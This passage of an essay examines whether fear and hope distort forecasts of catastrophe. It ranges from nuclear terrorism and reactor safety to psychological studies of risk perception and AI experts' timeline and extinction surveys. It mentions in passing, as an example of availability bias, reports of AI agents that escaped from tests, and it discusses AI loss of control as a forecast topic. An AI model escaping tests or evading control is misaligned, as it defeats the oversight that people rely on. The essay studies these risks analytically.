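| Attack within ten years | Average forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 29.2% | 0.085 |
| Major biological attack by terrorists | 32.6% | 0.106 |
| Major chemical attack by terrorists | 30.5% | 0.093 |
| "Dirty bomb" affecting a major part of a city | 39.8% | 0.158 |

A dirty bomb scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) found that none of the four attacks had happened. The Syrian government killed hundreds of people with sarin in 2013, but that doesn't count as the chemical attack because the question was about terrorists.

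All four scores are better than the 0.25 that someone would get by always saying 50%, but much worse than the 0.0001 for saying 1%. Scoring the experts' average forecast also makes them look more accurate than they were individually. Of the 79 who answered the nuclear question, four said 100%, which scores 1, and about 13 chose a figure in the fifties. Given those answers and an average of 29.2%, the mean of the individual scores must be at least 0.12.

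But do these scores show that the experts were too afraid? They are weaker evidence than they look. If the chance of a nuclear attack really was 29.2%, a decade without one was still the likeliest outcome. Even over two decades at that rate, the chance of no attack would be 0.708², or 50%. If we treat the four kinds of attack as independent, the chance of avoiding them all for ten years was

0.708 × 0.674 × 0.695 × 0.602 ≈ 0.20

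Lugar warned that the risks were not independent and put the combined ten-year risk at as much as 70%, which leaves at least a 30% chance of no attack. The experts were either unlucky or somewhat too pessimistic, and we can't tell which from these four questions.

Their forecasts about new nuclear states were far worse. On average, they expected 1.8 more within five years, 4 within ten and 7.5 within twenty. Only North Korea has become one since then, testing its first bomb in 2006. Of the 63 experts who answered the twenty-year question, 60 expected at least two new nuclear states, so their forecasts were too high, which points to bias rather than random error. The experts were all forecasting the same world, and a single decision by Iran to build nuclear weapons could have made some forecasts more accurate, but most would still have been too high.

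We can't say that fear caused this bias, because Lugar chose people whose opinions he valued, and many had spent their careers trying to stop the spread of weapons. Nearly four fifths said their country was spending too little on that effort, and nobody said too much. Lugar warned that the survey was not a scientific poll, but Booker and colleagues found that most of the documents citing it ignored the warning.

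About 16% of the ten-year nuclear forecasts were between 50% and 59%. That share is suspiciously high, since little more than 1% were in the forties and the same in the sixties. Many experts had probably answered exactly 50%, and some may have meant "I don't know". Leaving out all the answers in the fifties would lower the average from 29% to about 25%. Surveys that force people who have no idea to give a number can therefore make a group look more frightened than it is.

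### Rutherford, Fermi and the reactor safety study

Calm forecasters have made serious mistakes too. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, reviewed 25 years of research on turning one element into another. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), *Nature*'s report of the meeting where he spoke, says he warned that hopes of getting power this way were "the merest moonshine". In one account he was talking only about the methods and knowledge of the time, but in another he thought people would probably never get commercially useful energy from atoms.

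Leo Szilard read about the speech in a London newspaper. By his own account, he was crossing a street soon afterwards when he realised that an element that released two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. The usual date given is 12 September, the day after Rutherford spoke, although historians aren't sure of it. Szilard had read Wells's novel the year before, and he later said this was why he saw at once what such a reaction would mean.

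Rutherford had good evidence for doubting atomic power, because his colleagues were firing particles at atoms with machines that used far more energy than the reactions released. His mistake was to assume the same would be true of reactions that nobody had discovered yet. Szilard didn't know of a suitable element for a chain reaction either, and his early candidate, beryllium, doesn't work. A sensible physicist in 1933 could have thought he would probably fail. But scientists discovered fission only five years later, and the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima less than twelve years later.

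In 1939, Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!" to Szilard's worries. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Fermi told the physicist Isidor Rabi that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", by which he meant 10%. Rabi objected that 10% was not remote. Fermi's forecast has a Brier score of (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81, almost ten times worse than the Lugar average, but one event can't show that he was badly calibrated. He was willing to put a number on his doubts and, more usefully, he ran the experiments to test them.

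Officials have been too calm about reactors as well. In 1975 the US government's Reactor Safety Study estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. By March 2011 the world's power reactors had run for a combined 14,500 years or so, which implies about 0.7 such accidents at the study's rate. Three major ones had happened, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The chance of three or more at that rate was only about 4%. However, the study had examined two American designs, and Chernobyl's was very different. American reactors have run for over 4,000 years with one major accident, when the study's rate implies about 0.2. The chance of at least one was about one in five, so the American record alone doesn't refute the estimate.

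### Mueller's case against alarm

The political scientist John Mueller thinks people have exaggerated the nuclear danger ever since Hiroshima. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), he argues that the bomb has had little influence on history, because the memory of the Second World War was enough to deter the great powers from fighting another world war. He also argues that most countries never wanted nuclear weapons, which are expensive and of little military use. That would explain why warnings about their spread kept turning out wrong.

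He is even more sceptical about nuclear terrorism. He lists about twenty things a group would have to do to build and explode a bomb, such as obtaining the uranium, recruiting skilled people and avoiding detection. If each has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing them all is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. This calculation has the same weakness as Nate Silver's forecast about Donald Trump, since a group that passes the early stages probably has powerful help, which would improve its chances at the later ones. If there is a 1% chance that a group has such help, and a 90% chance that it then passes each stage, the total is 0.01 × 0.9²⁰, or about one in 800. I wouldn't trust either number, because untested assumptions account for the whole difference between them, which is a factor of more than a thousand.

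Mueller's critics can also point to luck. On 24 January 1961, four weeks after Snow's speech, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Several safety devices on one of them failed, and a government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. In September 1983 a Soviet computer signaled an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

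How much luck these cases involved depends on how close each one came to an explosion. If there were ten such incidents, each with a 10% chance of ending in an explosion, the chance of getting through all ten without one was 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If each had a 1% chance, it was 90%. The absence of an explosion therefore favours the 1% estimate, but by less than three to one. Near misses are evidence that accidents can get past several safeguards, but also that the remaining safeguards worked.

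A second reply is that people can act on a warning and prevent the predicted outcome. In 1991, for example, Lugar himself and Senator Sam Nunn, worried about the collapsing Soviet Union, wrote a law that paid to secure and destroy its weapons. By 2005 the programme had helped destroy 6,624 warheads and remove all nuclear weapons from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. If those three countries had kept their weapons, there might be twelve nuclear states today.

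This defence can be used to excuse any failed warning, so it needs evidence that somebody acted on the warning and that the action made a difference. Kennedy's supporters have some evidence, since American pressure stopped weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. But Sweden and Switzerland gave up theirs mainly because of the cost, which fits Mueller's explanation better. The defence is weaker for Lugar's experts. They estimated what would happen, so they should already have allowed for efforts to prevent it, while Kennedy described what might happen if diplomacy failed.

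The third reply is that only survivors can judge the forecasts. Imagine 100 worlds, 50 of which have a nuclear war. If only a fifth of those 50 still have historians afterwards, there are 60 worlds with historians, and 50 of them (83%) had no war. Judging by those worlds, historians would underestimate how likely war had been. If nine tenths of the worlds with a war kept their historians, the figure would be 53%, close to the true 50%. The effect is therefore large only for disasters that leave almost nobody alive. One terrorist bomb or an accident in North Carolina would have left plenty of people to record it, so this reply doesn't defend the forecasts of Snow or the Lugar experts.

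Mueller is right that forecasters have been too pessimistic about the spread of nuclear weapons for decades, and the record is long enough to show it. His case is weaker for nuclear war, because 81 years without one would be unsurprising if the yearly risk were 0.1%, and not very surprising if it were 1%. Over a century, those yearly risks add up to about a 10% and a 63% chance of nuclear war.

### The cost of acting on fear

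Mueller also argues that alarm itself does harm. Fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons helped to justify the 2003 invasion, which killed many more people than any nuclear accident has. Inspectors later found no active weapons programme.

Economists have estimated the harm from fear more precisely for nuclear power. After Fukushima, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors at once, and it closed the last three in April 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data to estimate how power stations would have operated without the closures. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and that the total cost was about $12 billion a year. In the version published in 2022, they estimated the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

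For comparison, suppose that ten reactors have major accidents at the worldwide rate of three in 14,500 years of operation, and that each accident eventually kills 10,000 people, which is more than the World Health Organization's estimate for Chernobyl. The expected toll is

10 × (3/14,500) × 10,000 ≈ 21 deaths a year

This is about a fiftieth of the estimated toll from the extra pollution. If an accident cost as much as the Japanese government's 2016 estimate for Fukushima, roughly $190 billion, the expected cost would be only about $0.4 billion a year.

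These estimates depend on what Germany would have done otherwise. It first decided to leave nuclear power around 2000, long before Fukushima, and it might have built less wind and solar power if it had kept its reactors. Researchers also use studies of pollution and health to calculate the deaths, and can't identify individual victims. Still, the gap is so large that the closures are hard to defend on safety grounds. Germans may have had other reasons that don't depend on a mistaken forecast, such as concern about nuclear waste or a strong dislike of rare disasters.

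Japan also closed its reactors after the Fukushima accident, and electricity became more expensive. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that people heated their homes less as a result, and that at least 1,280 more died from the cold between 2011 and 2014. Radiation from the accident has killed hardly anyone so far.

Marc Andreessen's complaint about regulation is harder to assess. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in 1990 that constantly changing safety rules had quadrupled the cost of an American reactor, after adjusting for inflation. When a regulator orders a change halfway through construction, workers have to redo what they have built while the owner keeps paying interest. If Cohen was right, public fear helped make nuclear power too expensive to compete, and coal plants killed people who would have lived if reactors had been built instead.

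Other evidence suggests a smaller role for regulation. Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and colleagues (2020) found that indirect costs, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the increase in the cost of American reactors between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings, the thick shells around reactors, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. Regulation may also have led to some of the extra supervision.

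American utilities later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and the end of the decade, many of them before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Demand for electricity had slowed and interest rates were high. South Korea, which also regulated reactor safety, reduced its construction costs by repeatedly building similar reactors. Regulation made American nuclear power more expensive, probably much more, but Andreessen's argument depends on regulation having caused most of the industry's decline, and these studies don't support that.

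## How fear and hope alter judgements of probability

We can't tell from the record of Senator Lugar's experts whether fear skewed their forecasts, but psychologists can test for this kind of bias directly. Their experiments show that feelings can alter judgements of risk, though the effects are often smaller and less reliable than people assume. Most of the volunteers were students or members of the public, so there is less evidence about experts.

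### Dread

In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked four groups of Americans to rate the risk of dying from 30 activities and technologies. They were 40 members of the League of Women Voters, 30 students, 25 members of a business and community club called the Active Club, and 15 professional risk assessors. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) made the rankings famous. These are four of the 30, with 1 as the riskiest:

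| | League | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 |

The original report, *Rating the Risks*, found that the groups meant different things by "risk", so their ratings alone don't show that fear made ordinary people overestimate the danger of nuclear power. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year, with a correlation of 0.92. For the other groups, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.62. The League members and students thought nuclear power killed fewer people in an ordinary year than anything else on the list.

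Almost 40% of the respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year was disastrous for nuclear power, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in a given year. Some of the respondents were probably far too pessimistic, but the study's figure left out later deaths from cancer, and the accident record has since cast some doubt on its probabilities.

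The groups also rated each hazard on nine qualities, such as whether people face it voluntarily and whether they can control it. Nuclear power was at or near the bad end of every scale. The researchers could predict the League members' and students' risk ratings almost perfectly from those groups' estimates of deaths and ratings of dread and deadliness. The experts' risk ratings weren't related to any of the nine qualities.

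A superintelligence would probably score as badly as nuclear power on most of these scales, because it would be unfamiliar, potentially catastrophic and hard to control. People might therefore call AI very risky without thinking a disaster likely, so their answers to the survey question "How risky is AI?" aren't forecasts. Slovic's experts seemed immune to dread, but AI experts may not be, because his experts could rely on death statistics for most of the hazards and there are none for superintelligence.

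The gap between experts and the public also looks different for AI. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) cites a forecasting project in which AI experts gave a median 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and a sample of college graduates gave 2%. Mandel notes that both groups could be right or both could be overestimating the danger.

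*The perception gap* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2012) reports that dread may lessen when people can compare a risk with more familiar ones. It also found that people accept a technology's risks more readily when they trust those who manage it. Comparing AI with nuclear weapons presumably increases dread of AI.

### The affect heuristic

The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge a thing's risks and benefits by how good or bad it feels. Someone who likes nuclear power will tend to call it both useful and safe, and someone who dislikes it will tend to call it neither. In practice, high risks and high benefits often go together, because people rarely tolerate a very dangerous technology unless it is also very useful.

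Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tested for the shortcut in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. They gave more than 200 students a short text about each of three technologies, covering only its risks or only its benefits. One group read that nuclear power had a good safety record, and their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. Their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text hadn't mentioned benefits.

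Across all the technologies, the texts changed the targeted rating in the intended direction in only half of the cases. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved the opposite way 23% of the time.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Three of the four kinds of text worked as predicted:

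| What the text emphasised | Predicted effect | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit rating falls | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit rating rises | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk rating falls | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk rating rises | −0.14 |

The exception may mean that people don't find a useless technology frightening. The experiment shows that information about risks can change judgements of benefits. It doesn't show that feelings cause the change, because the experimenters didn't manipulate feelings directly. A reader who is told that the government inspects every reactor might reasonably infer that the government finds reactors useful. Efendic and colleagues accept that this kind of explanation remains possible.

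Slovic's group found a similar pattern among toxicologists in Britain. They asked them to quickly rate how good or bad 30 chemicals seemed, and then to judge the risk from an exposure less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. Almost all the risks should have been negligible, but 95 of the 97 toxicologists tended to give higher risks to the chemicals they had rated as worse, with a median correlation of about 0.5. This is some of the best evidence that experts' feelings and risk judgements are correlated, though a toxicologist may dislike a chemical because of what they know about it.

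The affect heuristic could bias an AI forecast if someone reads about a promising AI-designed drug and then lowers their estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, even though the news is evidence only of AI's ability.

With more time, people may be less inclined to judge beneficial things as low-risk. In another experiment by Finucane and colleagues, 54 students rated 23 hazards, and about half had roughly five seconds for each rating. The average correlation between risk and benefit was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others. The sample was small, and a second analysis showed a less clear difference. Still, forecasters would be sensible to estimate benefits and risks on separate occasions and write down separate reasons for each.

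### Insensitivity to probability

Strong feelings might also make people pay less attention to probabilities. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked students to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When both prizes were certain, 70% took the money. When each came with a 1% chance, 65% preferred the kiss. In another experiment, students said what they would pay to avoid losing $20 or receiving a painful but harmless electric shock:

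| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The students would pay 18 times as much to avoid an almost certain loss of $20 as to avoid an unlikely one. But they would pay less than one and a half times as much to avoid an almost certain shock as to avoid an unlikely one, although the almost certain shock was 99 times as probable.

These results have not held up well. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a database of replications, records that a large international project, Many Labs 2, repeated the test with attractive prizes in 2018 and found a small difference in the opposite direction. That project didn't test the shocks, but in *A shocking experiment*, people who faced real ones treated probabilities much as other people do when money is at stake. In *Money does not stink*, however, volunteers were less sensitive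 to probabilities when they gambled with unpleasant smells than when they gambled with equivalent amounts of money. The effect may exist for some unpleasant outcomes, but these results don't justify assuming that it exists for all of them.

The experiments also measure choices rather than beliefs. The students knew the chance of a shock was 1% because the researchers had told them. Someone could likewise give a well-calibrated 1% chance of an AI catastrophe and then react as if it were 50%. But insensitivity to probability could still distort a forecast if a person feels the same dread at 0.1% and 10% and doesn't bother to work out which figure is more accurate. Writing the figures as 1 in 1,000 and 100 in 1,000 makes the difference harder to overlook.

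### Fear and anger

Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but they can push a judgement in opposite directions. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner (2001) asked some people to describe in detail things that frightened them and others to describe things that made them angry, then asked both groups how likely they were to experience various good and bad events. The angry people were more optimistic than the frightened ones. Lerner and Keltner's explanation is that frightened people feel uncertain and powerless, whereas angry people feel sure of what is happening and able to do something about it.

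In November 2001, two months after the attacks of 11 September, Lerner and other colleagues tested the idea again with 973 Americans. The people they made afraid saw greater risks from terrorism than the people they made angry. Overall, respondents put their own chance of being hurt in a terrorist attack within a year at about 20%, and the average American's at about 48%. The proportion of Americans actually hurt was practically zero. Some respondents may have used "50%" to mean that they didn't know, as some of Lugar's experts probably did, but it is hard to explain the whole error that way.

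The Hugging Face attack might frighten one forecaster and make another angry with OpenAI. If Lerner and Keltner's result carries over, the angry forecaster will give a lower probability of catastrophe after reading the same report. But their volunteers were judging events in their own lives, and an expert who spends weeks on a forecast may not stay angry that long. Having to justify a judgement can also help. In 1998, Lerner, Julie Goldberg and Philip Tetlock found that anger left over from an unrelated film clip had less influence on how people assigned blame if they expected to explain their reasons afterwards.

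### Desirability bias

In the classic experiment on desirability bias, people guess whether the next card from a deck will be marked. They know the proportion of marked cards, and the experimenter tells them whether a marked card will win or lose them something. People predict a marked card more often when it would win them something.

Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reviewed this research in 2007. They found a solid effect in the card experiments when people had to predict one outcome or the other, but little good evidence that wanting an outcome raises the probability people give it, so wishful thinking is much less well established than most people believe. Predictions and probabilities may differ because a person who must guess yes or no about an even chance is just as likely to be right if they choose the pleasant answer. If so, an executive who says that AI "will" cure most diseases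 is more likely to be showing the bias than one who has to give a percentage.

Evidence from outside the laboratory supports the existence of the bias more strongly but shows less about its cause. Cade Massey, Joseph Simmons and David Armor (2011) asked American football fans to predict results every week for a season. The fans were too optimistic about their favourite teams, and about as optimistic at the end as at the beginning. But fans choose their teams, and may know more about those teams' strengths than their weaknesses.

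Doctors make a similar error. Nicholas Christakis and Elizabeth Lamont (2000) compared doctors' forecasts for 468 terminally ill patients with how long the patients lived. The doctors were too optimistic about 63% of the patients and too pessimistic about 17%, and on average they overestimated survival by a factor of about five. Doctors who had known a patient longer were less accurate. This pattern fits desirability bias, but it could also arise because doctors see long-lived patients more often and so remember them better.

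People may even overestimate the chances of things they fear. Joachim Vosgerau argued in 2010 that when people have a stake in an outcome, good or bad, they can mistake their own excitement or anxiety for a sign that it will happen. So a forecaster who cares intensely about AI might overestimate the chances of both utopia and extinction, and underestimate the chance of a less dramatic outcome.

### Availability and vivid stories

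People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut that Tversky and Kahneman named the availability heuristic in 1973. Five years later Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked Americans how often various things killed people. The respondents thought accidents and disease killed about equally many, when disease killed about 18 times as many. Most asthma deaths don't make the news as tornadoes do, and the respondents thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, when asthma killed about 20 times as many.

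Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the American presidential election of 1976, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Afterwards, each group thought the outcome it had imagined was more likely, though nobody had received any new evidence about the election. Detailed stories about a rogue superintelligence or a world without cancer could have the same effect, in addition to the conjunction error they invite.

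Availability affects experts too. Roy Poses and Michele Anthony reported in 1991 that doctors who remembered treating more patients with bacterial infections of the blood judged new patients more likely to have one. An AI safety researcher who reads every day about agents that escaped from tests might make a similar error, and so might an engineer whose agents have always behaved well. It is reasonable for both to use their experience, but each has seen an unrepresentative sample.

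The obvious remedy is to start with how often similar events have happened and only then consider the vivid example. In a large forecasting tournament run for American intelligence agencies, less than an hour of training in this and similar habits improved people's Brier scores by roughly 6% to 11%. But the questions were about events within a year or so, and the organisers didn't test whether the training reduced the influence of fear or hope.

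### Feelings about AI

To show that fear raises estimates of AI risk, a researcher would have to frighten some people with something unrelated to AI and compare their estimates with those of a calm group. Most recent surveys instead measure feelings and expectations at the same time.

In a survey the Pew Research Center published in April 2025, 51% of the American public were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of AI experts. Only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of the experts. Feelings and expectations go together here, but we can't tell from the survey which causes which. Expectations may cause the feelings, since people who expect AI to take their jobs have a good reason to be concerned.

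Philipp Brauner and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 people in Germany about 71 possible developments in AI. How good or bad people considered a development was closely related to the risks and benefits they saw in it, but not to how likely they thought it was. This counts against the simple theory that people rate the futures they dread as more probable. But the finding compares developments, so fear might still affect individual people's forecasts.

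Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, randomly assigning them to read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe increased people's concern about catastrophe and didn't reduce their concern about immediate harms. What people read can therefore change how worried they are about AI. But headlines also convey information, such as that some scientists are alarmed, so the experiments don't separate the effect of fear from the effect of learning something new.

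### Careers, money and attention

The average forecast in a profession can be skewed even if nobody in it reasons badly, because people choose their jobs partly on the basis of what they already believe. Imagine 1,000 computer science graduates. A hundred of them think there is a 30% chance of an AI catastrophe, and the other 900 think it is 2%. Suppose that 20% of the worried graduates and 1% of the others go into AI safety, while 2% of the worried ones and 10% of the others join companies to build AI products:

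| | Worried | Not worried | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All graduates | 100 | 900 | 4.8% |
| AI safety researchers | 20 | 9 | 21% |
| Product developers | 2 | 90 | 2.6% |

The safety researchers' average is eight times the developers', although nobody has changed their mind or reasoned emotionally. A survey of either profession alone would misrepresent what the graduates believe. The safety researchers may still be right, since they may have chosen the field because they had studied the arguments more carefully. To test this, someone would have to record people's estimates before they choose a career and later score both groups on questions whose answers will be known by a set date.

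A job also gives people a reason to believe what suits their side. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues showed this in the 1990s with an experiment based on a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. They randomly made students the plaintiff or the defendant, gave both sides the same documents, and paid them for accurately predicting the judge's award, which could be up to $100,000. The plaintiffs' predictions were about $18,600 higher on average. When students learned their roles only after reading the documents, the gap was about $6,900. Because the roles were random, this is strong evidence that having a side can bias a forecast. In a later version, students who had to list the weaknesses of their own case disagreed much less.

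Professional forecasters are susceptible too. Roni Michaely and Kent Womack found in 1999 that when a bank had helped a company sell its shares, the bank's analysts recommended those shares more favourably than other analysts did. The shares they recommended performed worse than those recommended by independent analysts. AI company employees who own shares in their employer have a comparable interest in optimistic forecasts. A researcher at a charity for preventing AI catastrophes would find it awkward to conclude that the danger is negligible. Shares in a large AI company are worth far more than a charity salary, but we can't infer from this which group's forecasts are more distorted.

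The public then hears a selection of these forecasts. To explain why risks that experts consider minor can cause great public concern, *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposed that psychological, social and cultural processes can amplify or weaken people's response to a hazard. Claire Robertson and colleagues (2023) measured one such process using experiments in which the website Upworthy had shown readers different headlines for the same story. Each additional negative word raised the rate of clicks by about 2.3%. Editors therefore have a reason to prefer the more alarming of two equally good interviews about AI, while companies that want investors have a reason to publicise the most exciting promises. Moderate forecasters, who expect AI to be useful and somewhat dangerous, get less attention from both.

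### Bias and precaution

None of this means that people who want strict controls on AI must be overestimating the danger. Suppose that there is a 1% chance of a disaster, that people value the loss at 1,000, and that complete protection costs 5. The expected loss is

0.01 × 1,000 = 10

Protection is therefore worth twice its price, even though the disaster has a 99% chance of not happening. In general, a protective measure pays if

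p × L × r > C

where p is the probability of the disaster, L is the loss, r is the share of the risk that the measure removes, and C is its cost. In the example, complete protection pays at any probability above 0.5%. A measure that prevents only a third of disasters is worth about 3.3 and isn't worth buying.

People who agree on the probability can also value the loss differently. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes economic models in which people care more about safety as they get richer. Another holiday adds little to the happiness of someone who already has plenty, but they would still lose everything by dying. A richer society would therefore give up more growth for the same reduction in risk, even if its estimate of the probability stayed the same. Similarly, the League members may have wanted stricter rules for reactors because they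 considered 10,000 deaths at once worse than 10,000 separate deaths. Some people may disagree with that preference, but it isn't a mistake about probability.

Precaution becomes a bias when someone builds it into the forecast. A cautious adviser who believes the probability of a loss of 1,000 is 1% might report 5% to be on the safe side. The expected loss then appears to be 50 instead of 10, and a government might pay 40 for protection that is worth 10. If the government adds its own safety margin, it counts the same worry twice. It is better for the adviser to report 1% and argue separately that the loss would be very large.

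Researchers can test for this difference fairly easily by asking people how likely a disaster is, how bad the loss would be and whether a measure would work, and then checking which of these answers accounts for their support for the measure. If they support it because of how bad the loss would be, evidence that a disaster is unlikely will not change their minds much, and this is reasonable.

### Very large stakes and tiny probabilities

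Many people distrust this reasoning because someone could use it to justify almost any sacrifice by describing a large enough disaster. If someone values a loss at ten billion, a one-in-a-million chance of it has an expected loss of 10,000, and a one-in-a-billion chance has an expected loss of 10. A measure that costs 1,000 would be worth taking in the first case but not in the second. Nobody has a forecasting record good enough to tell the two probabilities apart, so the decision would depend on something close to a guess.

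Clancy faced this problem when he asked whether society should speed up science, given that biological research might help terrorists make dangerous viruses. The benefits of faster science outweigh the expected harm unless a catastrophe could end civilisation, in which case the answer depends on whose forecasts one believes. By his estimate, biological and other specialists gave an annual risk of extinction 140 times as high as superforecasters did. In one version of his model, someone who accepts the specialists' figures should oppose faster science if they value humanity's long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare. If the harm is proportional to the probability, someone who accepts the superforecasters' figures should oppose it only if they value the future at more than about 14,000 years. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but says there is little evidence on what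 the future is worth.

One answer to the objection is that precaution can carry large risks of its own. Mandel warns that an overly cautious civilisation might fail to develop a technology it needs to survive another threat. If a ban on advanced AI has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, it may also have a one-in-a-million chance of causing it, for example by delaying a vaccine against an engineered virus. Nobody can say which chance is larger, so the decision on a ban should not rest on either.

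The objection is much weaker against the estimates given by most AI researchers who are worried, since Carlsmith's 5% is not tiny. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive means 80 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. At 0.001%, the expected toll is 80,000. A government that can't tell which of these probabilities is right could begin with measures that are justified at both, such as requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. It would need much more confidence in the higher figure before banning a technology that might also save a great many lives.

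## What AI experts' forecasts show about fear and hope

A government choosing between a 1% and a 0.001% estimate of an AI catastrophe needs to know whether fear or hope has skewed either figure. It can't wait for the outcome, so researchers look for indirect signs of bias. Experts' shorter-term forecasts may repeatedly miss in the same direction. Their answers may depend on irrelevant things, such as their age or the question's wording. People who expect the worst from AI may also expect the worst from asteroids. Any of these would suggest a bias, but fear or hope wouldn't necessarily be the cause. For example, the planners who overestimated electricity demand may simply have extended a trend.

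### Surveys and predictions of when strong AI will arrive

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to the 1950s. More than a third of the predictors chose a date 15 to 25 years ahead. The experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the writer Kevin Kelly's suggestion that people predict a life-saving technology will arrive just before they would otherwise die. If so, older people should give earlier dates. Armstrong and Sotala compared each predicted date with the year in which the predictor could expect to die and found no such pattern. This is decent evidence against Kelly's suggestion, but not against the broader idea that hope biases forecasts. Their collection also included only public predictions, and people who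 think AI is 300 years away seldom write articles about it.

AI Impacts looked at selection bias in experts' forecasts, since people who expect strong AI soon are more likely to work on it. Researchers who specialised in general AI predicted earlier dates for strong AI than other AI researchers did, and AI Impacts thought this bias might amount to decades.

Larger surveys reduce this problem, because they include people who work on AI without much interest in its long-term future. Katja Grace and her colleagues have repeatedly surveyed authors of papers at leading AI conferences, 2,778 of them in 2023. They asked some when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when machines would be able to take over every occupation. These are the years by which the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance:

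| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job. The date for jobs should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in 2023 it was 69 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, attributes the gap to the time businesses need to adopt a technology. But Grace's team had told both groups to think about feasibility, not adoption, so the respondents probably pictured different things. The report adds that changing how the survey frames the same question can move the date by another 10 to 15 years.

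The "every task" date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier over the next year, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some surprise is normal, but a shift that large suggests the earlier respondents had expected too little progress.

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, published new dates from its panel of AI experts in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates are more cautious than the similar 2047 date from Grace's survey because they depend on that assumption. For experts, an 80% chance of arrival by 2100, with half of it falling before 2050, means only about a 40% chance by 2050.

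### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecast dates are weak evidence of fear, because people can dread an early arrival or long for one. Answers to questions about catastrophe are better evidence, but they also depend on the wording. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Other respondents estimated the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control AI, and their median was 10%. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Rating it higher resembles the error that Tversky and Kahneman found in forecasts about Poland.

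Many respondents also combined hope with fear. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

People answer surveys quickly, and nobody scores their answers. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, was an attempt to do better. It involved 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or catastrophic risks in general. According to Clancy, participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and experts and revised their answers. Next, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams so that the two groups could argue. Finally, everyone saw what other teams had concluded and could revise again.

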